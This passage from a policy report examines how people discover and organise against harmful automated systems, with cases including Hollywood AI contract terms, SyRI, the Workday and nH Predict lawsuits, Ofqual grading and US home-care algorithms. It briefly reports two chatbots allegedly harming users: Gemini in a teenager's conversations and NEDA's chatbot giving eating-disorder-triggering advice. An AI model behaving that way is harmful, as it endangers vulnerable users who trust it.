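The next contract took less than a month to negotiate, according to *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026). It runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and members approved it by about nine to one, on a much lower turnout than in 2023, as Screen Daily reports. The main subject was the guild's health fund, which is due to receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. The WGA blamed the fund's difficulties on rising medical costs and a shrinking industry, but did not say that AI had caused the industry to shrink.

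The contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one about training. If a company licenses scripts to an AI developer for training, it must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

The full text, published by the WGA (2026), limits this duty to licences where the developer is unaffiliated with the company, the company receives compensation, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio would not have to notify the guild if it trained a private model on its own scripts or supplied them to an AI business owned by its parent company. The duty also doesn't cover developers that take scripts without a licence. The guild cannot veto a deal, and the contract sets no deadline for the notice, so the discussion may come too late to change anything.

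Disney's agreement with OpenAI suggests why the guild wanted to be notified. Before the 2026 talks, Disney announced a three-year licence for OpenAI's video generator to use more than 200 of its characters. Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI* reports that the guild objected and planned to meet Disney. The guild could respond because the companies had announced the deal. The new term could alert the guild to licences that companies don't announce, but only those that cover training on writers' work, so a licence merely to depict characters might not count.

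### The actors' test for synthetic performers

In 2026 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a procedure that gives it earlier information about the use of synthetic performers, which are characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. Producers state that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one in such a role must notify the union and bargain with it. If they cannot agree, the union may go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned.

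Under the writers' contract, a company with an AI draft has to tell only the writer it hires, so the guild depends on that writer to report it. The actors' union, by contrast, hears about a synthetic performer from the producer and can ask for reasons. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the producer must show that the synthetic performer has an advantage over both a real actor and a digital replica of one. That makes safety a weaker excuse, since a replica could also do a dangerous stunt, and using one requires getting the actor's consent and paying them.

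But the contract does not define "significant additional value", so the first arbitrators may determine what it means. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers. The union had been expected to propose a simpler deterrent, a payment equal to the human actor's wage. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not accept it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had given the writers a similar reason in 2023.

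### Have the studios kept to the writers' terms?

The guild met every major studio individually after the strike. In 2025 its magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had seen no evidence of studios using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on such material. This report is somewhat credible because the guild had good reason to publicise a violation. But the guild relied on what studios and members told it, and a writer who received an unlabelled AI draft might not have known. The finding is also more than a year old, and the technology has improved since.

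In *Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance of November 2026, the WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. The guidance lists court briefs, letters and support for new laws, but no grievance or arbitration over Article 72, and none appears to have become public elsewhere. The studios may have complied, or the guild may have settled complaints privately or missed violations.

Journalists at POLITICO have shown that a union can enforce an AI clause. They won an arbitration over a contract clause that requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that substantially affect their jobs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*. But that clause, like the actors', requires the company to notify the union in advance.

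Writers have also noticed a use of AI that the 2023 terms do not specifically address. The guild now tells them to refuse AI transcription when they pitch over Zoom, because a transcript gives the company written material it hasn't paid for. Seeing this problem required an understanding of what writers normally get paid for, but not access to the transcription software.

Around the time of the 2023 strike, Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and helped negotiate for the guild, worried that studios might decide before 2026 that they no longer needed writers. That did not happen, but it is hard to say whether he was right to worry, because the contract's AI terms had removed much of the reason to try the cheaper method writers feared most. The quality of the software and doubts about copyright may also have discouraged studios. Nobody can separate these causes, because there is no comparable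 group of studios that the contract didn't cover.

### Early oversight or protection of income?

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the writers had raised an important question about who benefits from the technology and who suffers. Some writers defended the AI terms as protection for their pay, while John Rogers, a guild board member, told LAist that the terms made a larger philosophical point. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) supported the strike over pay but not the attempt to restrict AI.

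The terms are mostly about income and credit. They do not require anyone to check AI scripts for plagiarism or bias, or to disclose them to audiences. The studios pointed out in August 2023 that a guild member would get better terms for rewriting an AI script than for rewriting one bought from a British writer outside the contract. This suggests the terms were meant to stop studios from using AI to undercut guild members, rather than to protect human authorship in general.

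But the writers' interest in their own pay also led them to find the weakness in the contract. They claimed that a studio could generate a draft and pay only for a rewrite, and the studios could check this against their own pay rules. The prediction that studios would soon do this was much harder to verify, so the writers' stake was a better reason for caution about it. Closing the loophole was reasonable even if the prediction was wrong, because a studio with no plans to use AI drafts lost very little by agreeing to pay full price for rewriting them.

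## Can people organise against a system they do not know is judging them?

Hollywood's writers knew which studios they were dealing with and could read their own contract. Uber drivers knew that an app was managing them, so they could at least ask for their data. But a rejected job applicant may never learn whether software ranked her application, and a patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home may assume that a doctor made the decision. People in this position have sometimes organised, but often only after somebody else, such as a lawyer reading legislation or a journalist with internal documents, had found the system.

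### From an injury to a dispute

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, gives a well-known account of how disputes begin. It starts with an "unperceived injurious experience", a harm that the injured person has not noticed. *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes* summarises the three steps that follow. Naming is perceiving the experience as an injury, blaming is deciding that some person or organisation is responsible and ought to put it right, and claiming is demanding that they do.

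Hidden automation can stop a person from recognising an injury, identifying who caused it or making a claim. Suppose an employer's software ranks a 55-year-old accountant low because of her graduation date, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. She gets a standard rejection email, as most applicants for most jobs do, so she may not see it as an injury. If she does, she may blame her CV or the recruiter. Even if she suspects software, she doesn't know whether the employer or the vendor decided how it would rank people, and she has no ranking to show either of them. People with a Robodebt were better placed, because a letter told them how much they supposedly owed and to whom.

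Studies of grievances also cannot record harms that people never notice, as Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) pointed out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*. If a survey finds few complaints about hiring software, the software may work well, or applicants may not know about it.

The steps need not come in order. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, which draws on 572 articles that used or cited the framework, describes a process in which people can return to earlier steps. Someone may read about a lawsuit and only then see an old rejection as an injury. For collective action, people also have to recognise that others suffered the same harm from the same cause.

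### How campaigners stopped SyRI without seeing its model

System Risk Indication (SyRI) let Dutch public bodies pool their data on residents and search it for signs of fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. A risk model flagged people for possible investigation. The law did not require officials to tell people that the model had processed their data or flagged them. People might notice a later investigation without knowing that the model had led to it.

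The law was public, so campaigners challenged it. According to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, the coalition included civil liberties groups, the trade union FNV, a national council representing benefit claimants, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. Their case did not depend on finding a resident the model had wrongly flagged.

In Rotterdam, FNV also worked with residents of two neighbourhoods in the city's south that officials had chosen for a SyRI project. The residents could not see their own scores, but they could find out that officials had picked their neighbourhood, which made it easier to see the problem as a shared one. Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019, before the court ruled. Privacy First credits pressure from the lawsuit, although as a claimant it has an interest in saying so.

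The State replied that the legislation contained enough safeguards to protect privacy. It kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The secrecy counted against the State because the judges could not check how the model worked. The government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

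The court found the legislation unlawful, but it did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused anybody. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, had warned the judges of "significant potential threats to human rights", according to the American Society of International Law. The case never established how many of those threats had led to harm. It also offers little help against private companies, because an employer needs no special law to rank job applicants. Campaigners would have no statute to read or to ask a court to strike down.

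### Were the Workday applicants scored at all?

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him, as Hale reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026). Mobley could suspect a common cause because he had applied to all these employers through Workday's software. If each had used a different system, he would have had little reason to connect the rejections.

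Workday is the developer, and the employers are the deployers. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features the applicants challenge. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

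The court helped the group form. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim go ahead as a collective case, so that other applicants could receive notice and choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. To be part of the case, each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, but a rejection email would not normally reveal this.

In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The ruling let the claims continue but did not establish that they were true. The applicants then asked to bring nationwide class actions. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and to break up the group of applicants bringing age discrimination claims.

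Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses whether to turn on the features and how to configure them, and that the employers' own staff decide whom to reject. It also argues there is no evidence that the features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

One of its arguments uses the applicants' own statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If Workday's figures are right, more than four in five of these employers could not have used the features on the applicants. Evidently they can't tell from their own rejections which employers used the features.

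But the argument does little to show that the features are harmless. Suppose employers using a feature reject 95 of every 100 older applicants, while similar employers without it reject 90. Applicants would report rejections from both groups of employers, even though the feature had halved their chances of getting through. Detecting the difference would require rejection rates by age from many comparable employers.

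The lawsuit has not yet produced those rates. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained through the court process did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear Workday's request and the class motion on 9 March 2027. So far no court has found that the features discriminate, and Workday's filings do not settle whether the features scored any particular applicant.

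### How patients learned about nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide US Medicare benefits, mostly to older people. A member leaving hospital may need several weeks in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long such a stay will last. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. They say the tool compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients.

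Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). UnitedHealth confirms that it received appeals on his behalf. The family therefore knew about the harm and whom to complain to, but they could not have learned from an ordinary denial that software might have been involved.

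Much of the families' account of the tool comes from STAT, a health news website whose reporters had obtained internal documents and spoken to staff. The families sued in November 2023 as STAT was publishing an investigation, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. They allege that when patients and doctors asked for nH Predict's reports, employees refused because the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

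Patients also have to appeal to get a detailed explanation. Otherwise, they receive only a notice when their coverage is ending, according to a footnote in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, a patient has to claim before she has much basis for blame. Federal regulators control the contents of both documents, so the company is not solely responsible for what they leave out.

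| Statement | Who makes it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use nH Predict to help set dates for reviewing a patient's stay | UnitedHealth | The company's own account |
| Managers set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the estimate | STAT, citing internal documents, and the families | UnitedHealth denies the families' allegation |
| The tool replaced doctors in denying care | The families | UnitedHealth denies it, and no court has decided |
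| The tool has a 90 per cent error rate | The families | UnitedHealth denies it, and no court has decided |
| Denials of care after hospital more than doubled once UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A US Senate investigation | An investigators' finding that a judge cited in a ruling on documents |

UnitedHealth says that only doctors deny coverage and that they do not rely on nH Predict to do so. The nurses and therapists who coordinate care may approve a longer stay or refer the case to a doctor, but they may not refuse the stay themselves. However, nH Predict helps them decide when to review a case, much as the Dutch childcare model helped officials decide which parents to check. If the tool led them to review a slow-recovering patient earlier, she could lose coverage earlier, even though a doctor made the final decision.

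The Senate figure does not measure how much the software contributed to the rise in denials. UnitedHealth's plans began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, in July 2019, and stricter reviewers might have denied more care without any algorithm.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of appealed denials that the families believe are reversed, so it is not an error rate for all denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong decisions among the other denials could be lower. The families also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, but they take that figure from a study of Affordable Care Act plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

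Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. For every 1,000 denials, that means about 120 appeals, at least 96 reversals and about 880 denials that nobody appealed. These figures cover many insurers and kinds of care, so they can't be used to judge nH Predict either.

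In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court will therefore examine how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not whether each patient needed more care.

Suing has given the families information they could not have got as individual patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected in this kind of care. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It may withhold the source code,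 data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, which the judge did not consider relevant to a contract claim.

Three years after the families sued, no judge has certified a class. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to seek certification and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the judge has since extended one deadline and invited both sides to propose new dates for the others. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

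### Harm in private chatbot conversations

UnitedHealth's patients received similar notices from the same insurer, but chatbot conversations differ from one user to the next, and often only the user and the company can see them. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may not think it is harming her. Her parents may discover the conversations late, if at all, and may then see only a problem with their own child.

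A lawsuit against Google over a 13-year-old girl's use of its chatbot, Gemini, shows how little evidence a family may have even when it knows which company to blame. The complaint relies on logs from her school Chromebook, which contain mostly her side of the exchange. Bot Mutiny reports that Gemini's replies appear in the logs only where the girl pasted or repeated them, and that the complaint accuses Google of suppressing the rest of the conversation.

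Even two families with full transcripts might struggle to show a common cause, because a chatbot's replies depend partly on what each user has written. News of one lawsuit can lead other parents to look for similar exchanges. The company can search its stored conversations for a pattern that no single family could see, without waiting for a lawsuit.

### What people need to be told

These groups did not need source code to start. The SyRI coalition won without seeing the risk model, and the families suing UnitedHealth are going ahead without nH Predict's code. The Workday applicants lack a much simpler fact, which is whether the software scored them.

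A deployer would need to tell each person that it had used a named system in their case. A general statement that it "may use automated tools" would not be enough, because an employer that had never used the software could say the same. The notice should also name the developer. Otherwise, people rejected by different employers could not tell that those employers had used the same software.

People also need to know what the output was for. A complaint about a score that hides an application from the recruiter should differ from one about an estimate that sets a review date. They need the result and the main reasons for it, in a form they can compare with other people's, and early enough to appeal. UnitedHealth's patients could better decide whether to appeal if the detailed explanation came with the first notice.

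Telling people that a fraud detection system has flagged them could help a guilty person hide evidence. An agency could protect its investigation by delaying the notice until it has finished investigating or decided not to. People would still find out that the system had flagged them.

With these facts, people could find one another and ask a court or regulator to investigate further. An applicant still could not prove discrimination from her own score, just as an Uber driver could not prove it from his own records. Even a lawsuit may not produce the data for a wider comparison, as the Workday case shows.

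## How long does collective action take to stop a harmful system?

After people discover that a system is harming them, they still have to get somebody to stop it. In August 2020, English pupils did this in four days. Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho went to court over cuts to their care budgets in January 2012, and by late 2025 the state still had not replaced the software behind the cuts.

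### Where the time goes

Signal delay has several parts. People first have to recognise that a system may be hurting them. They then have to organise and gather evidence, usually at the same time. A court, regulator or deployer then takes time to respond, and shutting the system down may take longer still.

Suppose a system wrongly affects 5,000 new people every month. It takes 6 months for anyone to recognise the problem, 9 more for those affected to organise, gather evidence and file a case, 24 for the court to decide and 1 to shut the system down. By then, 40 months have passed and the system has affected 200,000 people. If the deployer had suspended the system when the case was filed, at month 15, the total would have been 75,000.

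Halving the time to recognition would spare 15,000 people, and halving the court's time would spare 60,000, but suspending the system when the complaint is filed would spare 125,000. If the complaint turns out to be wrong, though, suspension deprives people of whatever the system was doing well. These figures also depend on the system harming new people each month. When a state cuts home care, the same people go without help month after month, so delay makes their harm worse without adding many new victims.

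Victims may wait years for compensation after a harmful system is shut down. Robodebt stopped in November 2019, but some of its victims will not get their individually assessed payments until at least mid-2028.

### What 40 campaigns had in common

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied campaigns to make organisations abandon algorithms because of actual or possible harm. They looked for cases in earlier research, web searches and three databases of AI incidents, and asked academics and an advocacy group for more. Because American and European cases dominated, they also searched for cases from other regions. They chose 40 cases that covered a range of uses and had enough public documents to date the main events. They stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes.

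They sorted the events into six phases:

- **Discovery:** the public learns that the system exists or that it may do harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence about its results and about the decisions behind it.
- **Dissemination:** they publicise what they have found.
- **Dialogue:** the organisation answers its critics, or tries to discredit them.
- **Decision:** it keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or a court or legislature decides for it.
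- **Death:** the system goes out of use, and people may seek redress.

The phases can overlap, repeat or not happen at all. In Pittsburgh, a trial of software to predict where crime would occur began in February 2017, but the public did not hear of it until researchers published a paper 20 months later, in October 2018. Students then requested records and organised a petition. In June 2020, 40 months after the trial began, the city said it had ended.

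Publicity could greatly shorten the later phases. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, but the post spread widely, and within two days the association announced it would shut the chatbot down. The chatbot had been running since February 2022, so some users may have received similar advice more than a year earlier.

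Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study, mostly by their own choice. Critics who attracted a lot of attention online were more likely to get a prompt response, and press coverage was often a turning point. Every system ended by a court or executive enforcement took much longer to stop, in some cases several years. Most organisations did not revisit the decisions the system had already made, and most paid no compensation.

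Johnson and colleagues picked well-documented cases, searched in English and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its customers had dropped it. Failed campaigns that drew little attention were unlikely to be included, so 24 out of 40 should not be read as a success rate of 60 per cent. The sample also ends in 2023, and they warn that it may not describe how campaigns against newer generative systems unfold.

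Organisations that give in quickly to bad press never have to be sued, so those that end up in court are the more stubborn ones. Their stubbornness, rather than the legal process, probably explains some of the extra years that court cases take compared with publicity.

### Four days in August, after five months of warnings

In March 2020, ministers cancelled England's summer exams, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a formula to replace them. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except for very small groups, the formula left out the teachers' grades and combined their rankings with statistics such as the school's past results. An outstanding pupil ranked first at a school with a weak record could therefore miss the top grade.

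A-level pupils got their results on 13 August 2020. The grading formula had lowered 39.1 per cent of grades, about 280,000, according to Jersey Evening Post's *How the A-level and GCSE exam grading fiasco led to record results* (2020). Hundreds of pupils protested in London on 15 August, the day the education secretary told The Times there would be no U-turn. On 17 August, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that pupils would get the grades their teachers had given them. Schools received the revised A-level grades two days later.

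The first pupils harmed by the grading formula waited only four days for it to be dropped, but the government had been receiving warnings for five months. According to Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, officials told the education secretary on 16 March that adjusting teachers' grades might cause "a high level of challenge". *Exam Results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), an internal Cabinet Office note, describes what followed. Ofqual acknowledged in May that the formula could penalise strong pupils at weak schools, but thought correcting this would create unfairness elsewhere. On 24 June Jon Coles, a former senior official at the department who by then ran a group of schools, wrote to object that the formula left out teachers' grades. On 31 July an exam expert at Cambridge Assessment estimated that the formula would disadvantage between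 400 and 4,000 high-performing pupils.

The government decided to deal with those pupils through appeals after results day. MacNamara called this the wrong decision and wrote that officials could have corrected many of the problems in advance. She said Scotland had provided a dress rehearsal when it dropped its own downgraded results on 11 August after an outcry.

Ofqual's spring consultation had produced no warning. Oldroyd reports that 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the aims of adjusting grades between schools. But they were judging a principle before anyone could see what the formula would do to their own results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that few people had checked individual results before results day. It said that complaints about large gaps between teachers' predictions and final grades were predictable.

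### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016 Arkansas began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to decide how many hours of help disabled and frail elderly people would get at home. The help came through a programme of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours for the programme's roughly 8,000 recipients (Associated Press, 2018). RUGs put each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers fought the cuts, reports that a state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of recipients had lost hours. State officials had chosen the hours for each group, and they admitted in court documents that they had lost the data behind those choices.

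The cuts were obvious to the people losing care, and the first lawsuit came within four months. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016) names the plaintiffs as Bradley Ledgerwood, 34, and Ethel Jacobs, 90. In October 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not properly explained to a 90-year-old recipient why it was cutting her hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports that the state then rewrote its notices but kept using RUGs. Jacobs died before the court awarded legal fees, which Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* records as payable on behalf of her estate.

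Legal Aid tried again in a state court on 26 January 2017, this time for seven people, arguing that the state had adopted RUGs without describing it properly to the public. Within twelve days a judge temporarily barred the state from using RUGs to cut the seven people's hours. The order did not cover the thousands of others whose hours the state had cut, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit* reported. They waited another 15 months, until 14 May 2018, when the judge barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The dates are in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

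The ruling was about public notice, so it did not settle whether RUGs measured people's needs accurately, and it did not lead to safe decisions. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought RUGs, reports that the next system found 30 per cent of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many had their care cut before they could appeal.

Johnson and colleagues present a US$460,000 settlement as payment for harm done by RUGs. But Albarado (2023), in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*, dates the lawsuit to 2019, after the ban, so the suit concerned the later system. Three people received US$120,000 each, and Legal Aid received the rest for its expenses.

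### Home care in Idaho

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes software that Idaho used to set a yearly budget for the care of each adult with developmental disabilities. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer on an assessment form. For one woman, it began with US$24,476.75, subtracted US$3,190.68 for her age and added US$8,881.87 for her living situation before making other adjustments. The decision also describes how badly the state had built the tool. Analysts started with 3,512 records, many wrong or incomplete, and used 733.

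The state sent notices of budget cuts on 1 July 2011. When people asked how it had calculated them, it called the formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. They therefore had to sue in January 2012, partly to get the evidence they needed.

The state already had some of that evidence. It had once let staff review budgets on request, and they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. People with low budgets were presumably the most likely to ask, so the figure overstates how often the tool was wrong. It was still a strong reason to investigate the tool, but the state abolished the reviews.

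The court first stopped the cuts for the people who had sued. In March 2014 it extended this protection to everyone on the programme, about 3,600 people, and restored about US$16 million in assistance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014). The court ruled in March 2016 that the tool was unconstitutionally unreliable. Suspending the cuts therefore protected most people two years before the ruling on the software, although they had already waited 32 months.

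Replacing the tool has taken far longer. Under a settlement approved in January 2017, the state aimed to have a replacement within two years. It then missed a June 2022 court deadline. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), which found the state in contempt, explains part of the delay. The state had chosen an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. After the court ruled for the participants, the publisher refused to work with Idaho and the state had to start again.

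While people wait for a safe replacement, they keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The cuts stopped in under three years, but an overseer measuring the time to a safe replacement would count more than 14.

### Oregon's screening tool

In 2018, Oregon's child-welfare hotline began using an algorithm that gave each family a risk score to help social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. On 19 May 2022, the state's child-welfare department told staff that they would stop using it at the end of June.

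Johnson and colleagues treat this as an example of the power of the press, because the announcement came shortly after an Associated Press investigation of the Pennsylvania tool on which Oregon had modelled its own. The Pennsylvania tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children when it was first in use. After the investigation, a US senator from Oregon asked the department about racial bias. But *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) also reports that the department said it had long been considering a change. The department would not explain its decision or say what disparities had influenced it.

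No organised group of affected families appears in these accounts. A family would know that a social worker had visited but would have little reason to suspect that a tool had scored them. Journalists were already looking into the tool, and Feathers (2021), in *Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data*, had asked the state for average scores by race and disability. Nobody can calculate the signal delay, because no public evidence shows when the tool first harmed a family, or whether it treated Black families in Oregon unfairly.

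### Why some systems fall faster

A-level pupils could recognise a common problem and start organising within hours because they all got their results on the same morning and Ofqual published the share of lowered grades. People in Arkansas and Idaho could see their own losses, but each received a separate letter that did not properly explain the cut, and families in Oregon had even less information.

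Legal help made up for some of this. Legal Aid's lawyers spent 378.9 hours on the first Arkansas lawsuit alone, and the Idaho team needed about 2,000 hours and more than US$40,000 of expert advice to reach a settlement. Few home care recipients could have paid for that. The pupils won before any court had to rule.

The time also depends on what the deployer can use instead. Schools had already submitted teachers' grades, so Ofqual could switch to them almost at once, though the share of A-level entries graded A or above rose from 27.6 to 38.1 per cent. Oregon had another screening method ready that was already used elsewhere. Idaho had nothing it could safely switch to, so the court protected people's budgets while the state looked for a new tool.

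### Late action or ignored warnings?

The table below compares the timing of the four main cases. In the Dutch case, first use is when the risk model and group fraud investigations began, and the halt is when the court rejected the all-or-nothing repayment rule. The Uber row covers automatic deactivation in Europe. The writers acted before studios were using AI widely, so there was no system to halt.

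| Case | First use | First documented warning | Organised action | Halt | Major redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | By 2005 | By 2017 | October 2019 | Incomplete in February 2024 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014 | 2016–17 | November 2019 | 2020, 2021 and 2026 |
| Uber deactivations | By 2018 | 2019 | November 2019 | By October 2026 | None by October 2026 |
| Hollywood writers' strike | Before wide deployment | June 2022 | May 2023 | Not applicable (terms agreed September 2023) | Not applicable |

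In the Dutch and Australian cases, official advisers had warned the government about the rule or method before the first use listed here. Affected people later repeated the advisers' warning. Even if they had protested immediately, they would have reached institutions that had already chosen to disregard the warning.

Robodebt also complicates the finding that courts are slow. The department stopped relying on income averages nine months after Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court. Most of the delay came earlier, when the only rulings on the scheme were from the tribunal, which heard cases in private.

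Uber's drivers were not especially late to act. They waited until August 2026 for the regulator's decision on deactivations, partly because they lacked the records to prove what they suspected and only the regulator could gather that evidence.

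## Whose harm goes unreported when oversight depends on organised groups?

Idaho's care recipients waited years for a remedy, but they reached a court, so there is a record of when they complained and how long the state took to respond. People who never complain leave no such record. If they differ from the people who do, an overseer who waits for fire alarms will hear a lot about some groups' problems and almost nothing about others'.

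### Why people stay silent

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained one reason harmed groups stay silent. Suppose a lawsuit would cost €50,000 and save each of 10,000 people €300. Winning is worth €3 million to the group, but no member would pay €50,000 to save €300. If everyone gave €5, that would cover the cost. But each person would get the €300 whether or not she contributed, and her €5 makes almost no difference to whether the case goes ahead. This is the free-rider problem, and Olson concluded that large groups often fail to act on an interest all their members share.

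He allowed for exceptions. One member may have so much at stake that acting alone is worthwhile. Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the childminding agency in Eindhoven, was in something like this position. An organisation can also offer a benefit only to those who contribute, as a union does when it gives legal help to members. Courts sometimes reward the people who did the work. In the second Robodebt settlement, the class action's representatives are due to receive A$20,000 to A$25,000 each for years of inconvenience, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*, though they could not have counted on that money when they came forward.

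Many people would stay silent even if they knew nobody else would act. A lawyer costs money, and a parent who works two jobs may not have time to wait on hold to a call centre. Language can also be a barrier. Uber, for example, gave French drivers information about their own data in English. Some people fear retaliation, which was reasonable in Australia after a minister used benefit recipients' information in the media to answer critics. A migrant whose residence permit is due for renewal may avoid any dispute with the state, however strong his case. Others are ashamed, and someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud may pay the alleged debt so that her family never finds out.

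The same people often face several of these obstacles to complaining, and many of these people deal with benefit agencies or gig platforms. Free legal help would remove the expense but not the shame or the fear of losing a permit.

### What a count of complaints leaves out

The number of reports an overseer receives from a group, assuming that each harmed person reports at most once and nobody else does, is:

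reports = group size × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the share of the group that the system harms. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who complain, sue, protest or otherwise make the harm known. Here are two invented groups of the same size:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate | 2% | 6% |
| People harmed | 200 | 600 |
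| Reporting rate | 30% | 5% |
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Harmed people who do not report | 140 | 570 |

The system harms Group B three times as often as Group A, but Group B sends half as many reports. An overseer who starts with the group that complains most will therefore start with Group A. Group B would send more reports than Group A only if its reporting rate rose above 10 per cent.

The overseer cannot tell how many people a system harmed from the number of reports alone. Thirty reports from 10,000 people could mean that the system harmed 30 people and all of them complained, or that it harmed 3,000 and 1 per cent complained. Trends in reports are just as ambiguous. If a deployer moves its complaint form to a page that few people can find and Group B's reporting rate halves, the group's reports will fall from 30 to 15 even though the system still harms 600 people.

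### Measuring silence in New York

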